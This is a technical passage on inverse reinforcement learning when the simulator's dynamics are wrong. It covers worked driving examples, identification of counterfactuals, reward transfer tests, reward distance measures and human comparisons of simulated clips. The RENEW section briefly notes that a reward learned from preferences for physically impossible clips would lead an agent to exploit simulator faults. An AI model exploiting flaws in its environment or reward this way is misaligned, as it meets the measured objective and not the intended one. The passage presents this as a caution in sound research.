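Suppose the short road at the fork succeeds with probability 0.8 in reality and 0.95 in the driving simulator, and the learner assumes 0.95 for both sets of recordings. Drivers who have practised in the simulator learn its odds and take the short road 63% of the time in simulation, and the learner infers the correct reward from those recordings. It infers a penalty of 1.35 from their real trips. The two inferred rewards differ even though the drivers want the same things in both places.

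Now suppose the drivers are new to the simulator and still expect the same odds as on the real road. They take the short road 31% of the time in both settings, so the learner infers a penalty of 1.35 from both, which is wrong in each case. A useful comparison therefore needs separate estimates of the dynamics on the road and in the simulator, and some evidence of what drivers expect in each.

Ratios between rewards are more informative than their absolute sizes. If people simply behave more erratically in a simulator, every difference between rewards shrinks by about the same factor. But if a crash feels less serious because nobody can get hurt, avoiding the ditch becomes less valuable relative to saving time.

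Robot policies allow a cleaner version of this comparison because the same network can act in both settings, whereas people may be bored or less afraid in simulation. Pham ran three pretrained policies on 11 tasks with real objects and with simulated copies. Two policies each succeeded on 67% of real trials, but on only 33% and 45% of trials with the best simulated objects. The third fell from 33% to 20%. Across tasks, the correlation between real and simulated success ranged from 0.34 to 0.68. The policies were identical in both settings, so none of these differences reflected a change in objective. Human drivers could likewise perform differently in simulation even if they took the task just as seriously.

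Replayed traffic causes a more specific error because it does not react to the learner's car. The car behind brakes only where the recorded driver merged, so a learner that merges anywhere else may get hit.

Suppose a driver merges at 30% of similar opportunities, and merging is always safe on the road because the car behind reacts. In the replay, merging remains safe at those 30%, but at the other 70% it causes a collision with probability 0.2. If a collision is worth 20 less than a completed merge and γ is 0.9, this risk lowers the expected value of merging there by 3.6. The risk would help explain why the driver stayed in lane so often, so the learner infers less reluctance to merge. Under the single merging reward that best fits all the choices, the driver would merge at 79% of opportunities in traffic that reacts.

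This problem gets worse if the learner can also adjust the reward for colliding, because it can then keep improving its fit to the recording by raising the reward for merging and lowering the reward for colliding without limit. The driver merged at every opportunity that was safe in the replay and at none that was dangerous, and so appears to value merging highly, to be strongly averse to collisions, and to know in advance which cars will brake.

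## Tests that tell the expert's objective from a simulator artefact

A policy trained on the inferred reward in the simulator is almost guaranteed to match the expert, because IRL algorithms adjust the reward until the two agree. Comparing them is therefore a weak test of the reward, although it is the most natural one. At the fork, the learner with the optimistic simulator reproduces the driver's 31% share for the short road exactly, despite the false penalty of 1.35 in its inferred reward. Holding back some of the demonstrations doesn't help either, because the reward will also predict 31% for trips the learner never saw, provided the drivers made them on the same unrepaired road.

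The same recordings are more useful for comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. About six real trips in 100 end in the ditch, compared with one or two in the simulator. If the simulator were right, six or more accidents on 31 short-road trips would occur in only about one of 250 such records. This check needs no new data, but it works only for actions the expert takes fairly often, and it does not show how much the error has affected the inferred reward.

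### Varying the simulator's settings

A researcher can find out which parts of a reward depend on the simulator by changing a simulator setting, inferring the reward again from the same demonstrations, and comparing the two rewards. If the state values are known, the researcher can calculate the difference with the artefact formula instead of repeating the inference. Moving a probability ε from next state s″ to next state s′ changes the inferred reward by −γε(V(s′) − V(s″)). For the short road, each percentage point added to the simulated chance of success lowers the inferred reward by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09.

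| Simulated chance of success | Inferred reward for the short road | Simulated share taking it | Predicted share after a full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 31% | 81% |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0 | 31% | 73% |
| 0.85 | −0.45 | 31% | 63% |
| 0.90 | −0.90 | 31% | 52% |
| 0.95 | −1.35 | 31% | 41% |

Every row fits the driver's choices perfectly, so the fit can't be used to choose between the rows. The range of settings to try should come from the data. With 31 recorded trips on the short road, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of about 0.07, and varying it by two standard errors either side of 0.80 gives inferred rewards from 1.26 to −1.26. These recordings therefore don't establish whether the driver likes or dislikes the short road.

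An inferred reward can change with the simulator's setting and still be correct. If the driver really did dislike the short road, the inferred dislike would change by the same 0.09 per point. Stability doesn't prove that a reward is correct either, because the error may come from an assumption that nobody varied. If the learner wrongly assumes that the goal and the ditch are equally valuable, the chance of success has no effect, and the learner infers a reward of −1.8 for the short road at every setting. Testing too narrow a range causes a similar problem. Someone who tried only settings between 0.90 and 0.99 would find a dislike of the short road every time.

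Other assumptions, including the discount factor, deserve the same treatment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites behavioural research in which people discount the future hyperbolically, at a rate that falls over time, whereas most IRL methods assume a constant rate.

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that in a dynamic choice model, an assumption about the random shocks affects both the estimation of rewards and the solution of the model for a changed environment. A simulator's settings also affect both steps, and the two errors can cancel. Suppose minor roadworks raise the short road's real chance of success from 0.80 to 0.81. An engineer who keeps the inferred reward and raises the simulator's figure from 0.95 to 0.96 will correctly predict a share of 33%. An engineer who keeps the same reward but enters the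 true figure of 0.81 will predict 11%. A successful prediction of a small change is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

### Predictions that survive an ambiguous reward

A stricter test is to predict what the expert will do after a larger change and then watch. A failed prediction is hard to interpret, though, because the demonstrations may not have been enough to determine the reward, even with a perfect simulator. Economists who work with dynamic discrete choice models have studied which predictions can be made without fully determining the reward.

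Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, begin from the fact that the data leave one free number per state. They choose a reference action J and treat its rewards as the free numbers. If r_a lists the rewards for action a in every state, and P_a is that action's transition matrix, then

r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

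The term b_a depends only on the observed choices and the dynamics. Now suppose a change in the world replaces each r_a with H_a r_a + g_a, where H_a rescales or mixes the rewards and g_a adds known amounts, and perhaps alters the dynamics too, so that M_a becomes M̃_a. Every reward that fits the old behaviour predicts the same new behaviour exactly when

H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J

for every action a other than J. If the condition holds, r_J drops out of the prediction and nobody needs to know it. A researcher can check this from the transition probabilities alone. The table gives the main cases, with driving examples.

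| Change | Do the data determine the new behaviour? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to rewards | Yes | A toll of a known size |
| Removing an action | Yes, if the other actions lead where they did before | A road closure |
| Changing one action's reward by a percentage | Generally no | A road that becomes 10% less tiring |
| Changing the transition dynamics | Generally no | A repaired road |
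| Adding an action | Only if its reward and dynamics are suitable combinations of existing ones | A new road |

The data may determine one prediction but not a similar one. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, they determine how the manager would respond if a new engine cost a fixed amount more, but not if the cost of replacement rose by 10%, because 10% of an unknown number is also unknown. Correct assumptions about the form of the reward can make some of these undetermined predictions possible. For example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that researchers can predict the effect of more volatile demand, which firms don't control, if they have correctly specified how demand enters profits.

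These results assume that the researcher knows the transition probabilities, but they are also useful when the simulator is in doubt. Suppose the police introduce a fine worth 5 for ending up in the ditch. Under the real dynamics, every reward that fits the driver's earlier choices predicts that the short road loses 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 in value and that its share falls from 31% to 15%. In the optimistic simulator, the road loses only 0.225 and its share falls to 26%. If the real share falls to 15%, ambiguity in the reward cannot explain the difference, so the simulator or the model of the driver must be wrong. A toll for entering the short road would not help, since both sets of dynamics predict the same response to it.

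A repair changes the dynamics, so it does not have this advantage, but a researcher can still calculate the range of possible responses. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop a way to do this. They search over all the rewards that fit the data and satisfy some mild restrictions, and report the lowest and highest predictions. Suppose the learner at the fork knows only that the goal is worth between 0 and 20 more than the ditch. The possible shares for the repaired road then run from 31% to 94% under the real dynamics, and from 31% to 52% under the optimistic simulator. The driver's actual share of 73% is outside the simulator's range, so it counts against the simulator whatever the driver's reward is within those limits.

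Such ranges also show which assumption a conclusion depends on. An earlier study of export subsidies found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of entry the worst. The 2026 analysis confirms this ranking under weaker assumptions. But if the amount a firm recovers when it leaves the export market can vary with its circumstances, entry subsidies may give the best return.

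Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to measure state values directly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) studied American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops. An existing model set some of the costs of switching land use to zero because there was little guidance on their size. Kalouptsidi's team used farmland resale prices to measure state values and found that the zeros were wrong. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to better crop returns, because the data determine that response. They predicted different responses, some in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax. A robot's states have no resale market, but in commercial driving, something like the price of a delivery slot might serve a similar purpose.

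### Retraining a policy under different dynamics

If the expert cannot demonstrate the task under new dynamics, a researcher can discard the learned policy, keep the reward, and train a fresh policy elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this the standard test for adversarial IRL. They noticed that a discriminator with an unrestricted function f(s, a) converges to log π(a | s), the pseudo-reward described earlier, which does not transfer. They therefore split f into two parts,

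f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where h can absorb potential shaping and only g is kept as the reward.

In their theory, g transfers to any dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment satisfies a "decomposability" condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and the condition requires chains of these links to connect all states. When each action has only one possible outcome, any shaping hidden in g must give the same potential to all the states that can follow a given state. The links extend this equality to all states, so the hidden shaping is a constant.

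In the first transfer task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved from one side to the other between training and testing. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. In the second task, a four-legged robot learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The next table shows average returns over five runs, along with results on a standard, unchanged ant task.

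| Method | Ant, unchanged | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| State-only adversarial IRL | 1,089 | 130 |
| Copying the expert's policy adversarially | 1,359 | −59 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,538 | 316 |

The method that infers no reward imitated the expert better, but it failed completely once the robot's body changed, whereas the inferred reward produced a crawling gait on the two hind legs. The inferred reward transferred only partly, since a policy trained on it scored about 41% of what one trained on the true reward did.

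Later researchers found poor transfer in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review these failures and call the decomposability condition overly restrictive. They propose instead requiring that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the transition matrix under the expert's policy and n is the number of states. They prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that the failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithms used in training.

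Neither condition is sufficient when outcomes are random. Suppose the next state is drawn at random from all the states, with the same probabilities whatever the action. All states are linked, and P − I has the required rank. But the agent's actions make no difference, so its behaviour is equally consistent with every state-only reward. The rank condition does not detect this because P averages over the actions, while the ambiguity depends on how the actions differ. Random matrices are also poor models of a road or a robot, where each state leads to only a few others.

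The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more persuasive than their theory. They kept the adversarial framework and changed only the training algorithms, across three pairs of mazes and two altered ants. Rewards transferred well when the algorithm in the first environment learned only from its current policy's rollouts and the algorithm in the second reused old ones. In all five tasks, that combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Reusing old rollouts during reward inference gave poor results. A failed transfer test may therefore be due more to the optimiser than to the reward, so it is worth repeating with a different algorithm before drawing conclusions.

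Another objection to state-only rewards is that they leave out how an action feels to the expert or how much effort it takes, even if the expert cares about these things. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) lets the reward depend on actions, but only through a compressed description of the state and action that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. On four simulated robots with changed dynamics, the learned rewards agreed better with the true reward and led to higher returns than those from earlier adversarial methods.

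A transfer test between two similar simulators proves little, because reward inference and plain imitation did about equally well in the experiments by Villin and colleagues when all the environments were equivalent. Good transfer also does not prove that a method has found the expert's reward. RIME, a robust imitation method that infers no reward, had a worst-case loss of 4.9 in unseen environments, compared with 18.2 for IRL from a single environment, although RIME had the advantage of demonstrations from several environments.

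All these studies inferred the reward under the same dynamics the expert faced, so they test for shaping and other ambiguity but not for simulator artefacts. A new environment can expose an artefact only if it differs from the simulator where the simulator is wrong. At the fork, retraining on the repaired road would reveal the false penalty, but retraining with a different long road would not.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

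When researchers have planted the true reward, they can skip the policy and compare the two rewards directly. The difficulty is to ignore differences that don't matter, such as shaping and scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which they called EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

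C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E(γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′))

where E averages over an action A and states S and S′, drawn independently from fixed distributions, with S and S′ drawn from the same one. Adding potential shaping to r leaves C unchanged because the extra terms cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

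EPIC doesn't require the transition dynamics, which helps when they are uncertain, and Gleave's team proved that a small distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising one instead of the other, even under dynamics the researcher has not seen. But EPIC draws the next state S′ independently of the current state s, so its average includes impossible moves. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and two rewards agree on every possible move but differ by 100 for an impossible jump from the fork back to the driver's home. EPIC then lowers the standard form of every real move out of the fork by 25 for one reward and not the other. A reward network has no training data on impossible moves, so its values there are arbitrary, and the EPIC distance may be large between rewards that produce identical behaviour.

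Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues addressed this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Their distance, DARD, draws the states from a transition model, with S′ following s and S″ following s′:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E(γ r(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S′, A, S″))

The shaping terms still cancel, and most of the moves in the average are now possible. The last term can still pair two states that never follow each other, but both states are close to the move being scored. In simulated physical tasks, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did.

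Unlike the STARC distance, EPIC and DARD both count redistribution as a difference, although it is harmless and leaves each action's average reward unchanged.

A dynamics-aware distance also depends on which dynamics the researcher chooses. In the optimistic simulator, the true reward ranks the short road first and the inferred reward ranks the long road first, so their STARC distance is 1. On the real road before the repair, it is 0. A distance calculated in a faulty simulator may therefore be too high or too low. It seems sensible to report the distance under several plausible dynamics, including those of the environment where the reward will be used.

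### Asking people to compare trajectories

Demonstrations reflect both what the expert wants and what the expert expects to happen. Comparing two completed trips can separate these, because the outcomes are known. Suppose a researcher asks the driver to choose between two trips that both reached the goal, one by each road. The long trip is worth 8 under both rewards, while the short trip is worth 9 under the true reward and 7.65 under the inferred one. If the driver's answers follow the same soft-optimal rule as the driver's choices on the road, the driver should prefer the short trip 73% of the time under the true reward and 41% under the inferred one. The repaired-road test gives the same figures, but this comparison doesn't require repairing the road. However, people may choose differently in an interview than on the road.

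People can also judge the simulator. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) proposes asking them which of two simulated clips is more physically realistic and using the answers to correct the dynamics model. The wording of the question matters because people who are asked which clip is better at the task may choose an impossible one, such as a clip where the agent passes through a wall and reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven. A reward trained on that answer would encourage the agent to exploit the simulator's fault.

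The method adapts the usual formula for learning rewards from preferences. Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model gives to the transitions in clip σ. The predicted probability that a person will call σ more realistic than σ′ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ)))

and training adjusts the model to make the recorded answers likely. RENEW trains several models and generates more of its clips from states where they disagree. It then retrains the models and repeats the process. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the model predicted correctly, after 1,600 comparisons.

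| Maze size | Before | Clips from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons of randomly chosen clips made the model worse, whereas RENEW improved it. Comparisons are still an inefficient substitute for data, since the basic method needed about a million of them to match or beat 1,000 recorded transitions when learning the dynamics from scratch. The answers all came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people, so the experiments show what perfectly reliable judges could achieve.

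Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious faults, such as objects passing through walls. The error at the fork is harder to see because arriving safely and ending up in the ditch both look realistic, and nobody can tell from a clip whether accidents happen 5% or 20% of the time. If people always called the safe trip more realistic, training on their judgements would push the simulated chance of success towards 1 and make the artefact larger. Recorded outcomes are a much better guide to probabilities. Human judgement is probably most useful for rare situations with no recordings, where a simulator can be wrong in ways that anyone would notice.

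### An order of checks when real data are scarce

A team with a few hundred real recordings could start with the checks that cost least:

1. Compare simulated and recorded outcomes for the actions the expert takes often. If they disagree, correct the simulator and infer the reward again instead of keeping the old one.
2. Infer the reward at both ends of the range of settings that the recordings allow, and set aside any part that changes sign. Vary the assumptions about state values and discounting too.
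3. Ask the expert to compare completed trips with the same outcome, especially where the second check left the sign in doubt.
4. Look for a change in the real environment to which the competing simulators predict clearly different responses, whatever the reward. A fine for ending up in the ditch is one example.
5. Spend the remaining real trips on that change. If it is a full repair and the end values are known, 20 trips may be enough. The driver would take the short road on about 15 of them, which would happen only about once in 400 times if the inferred reward were right.
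6. Retrain a policy under the new dynamics last, with more than one training algorithm, since this is the most expensive check and the hardest to interpret when it fails.
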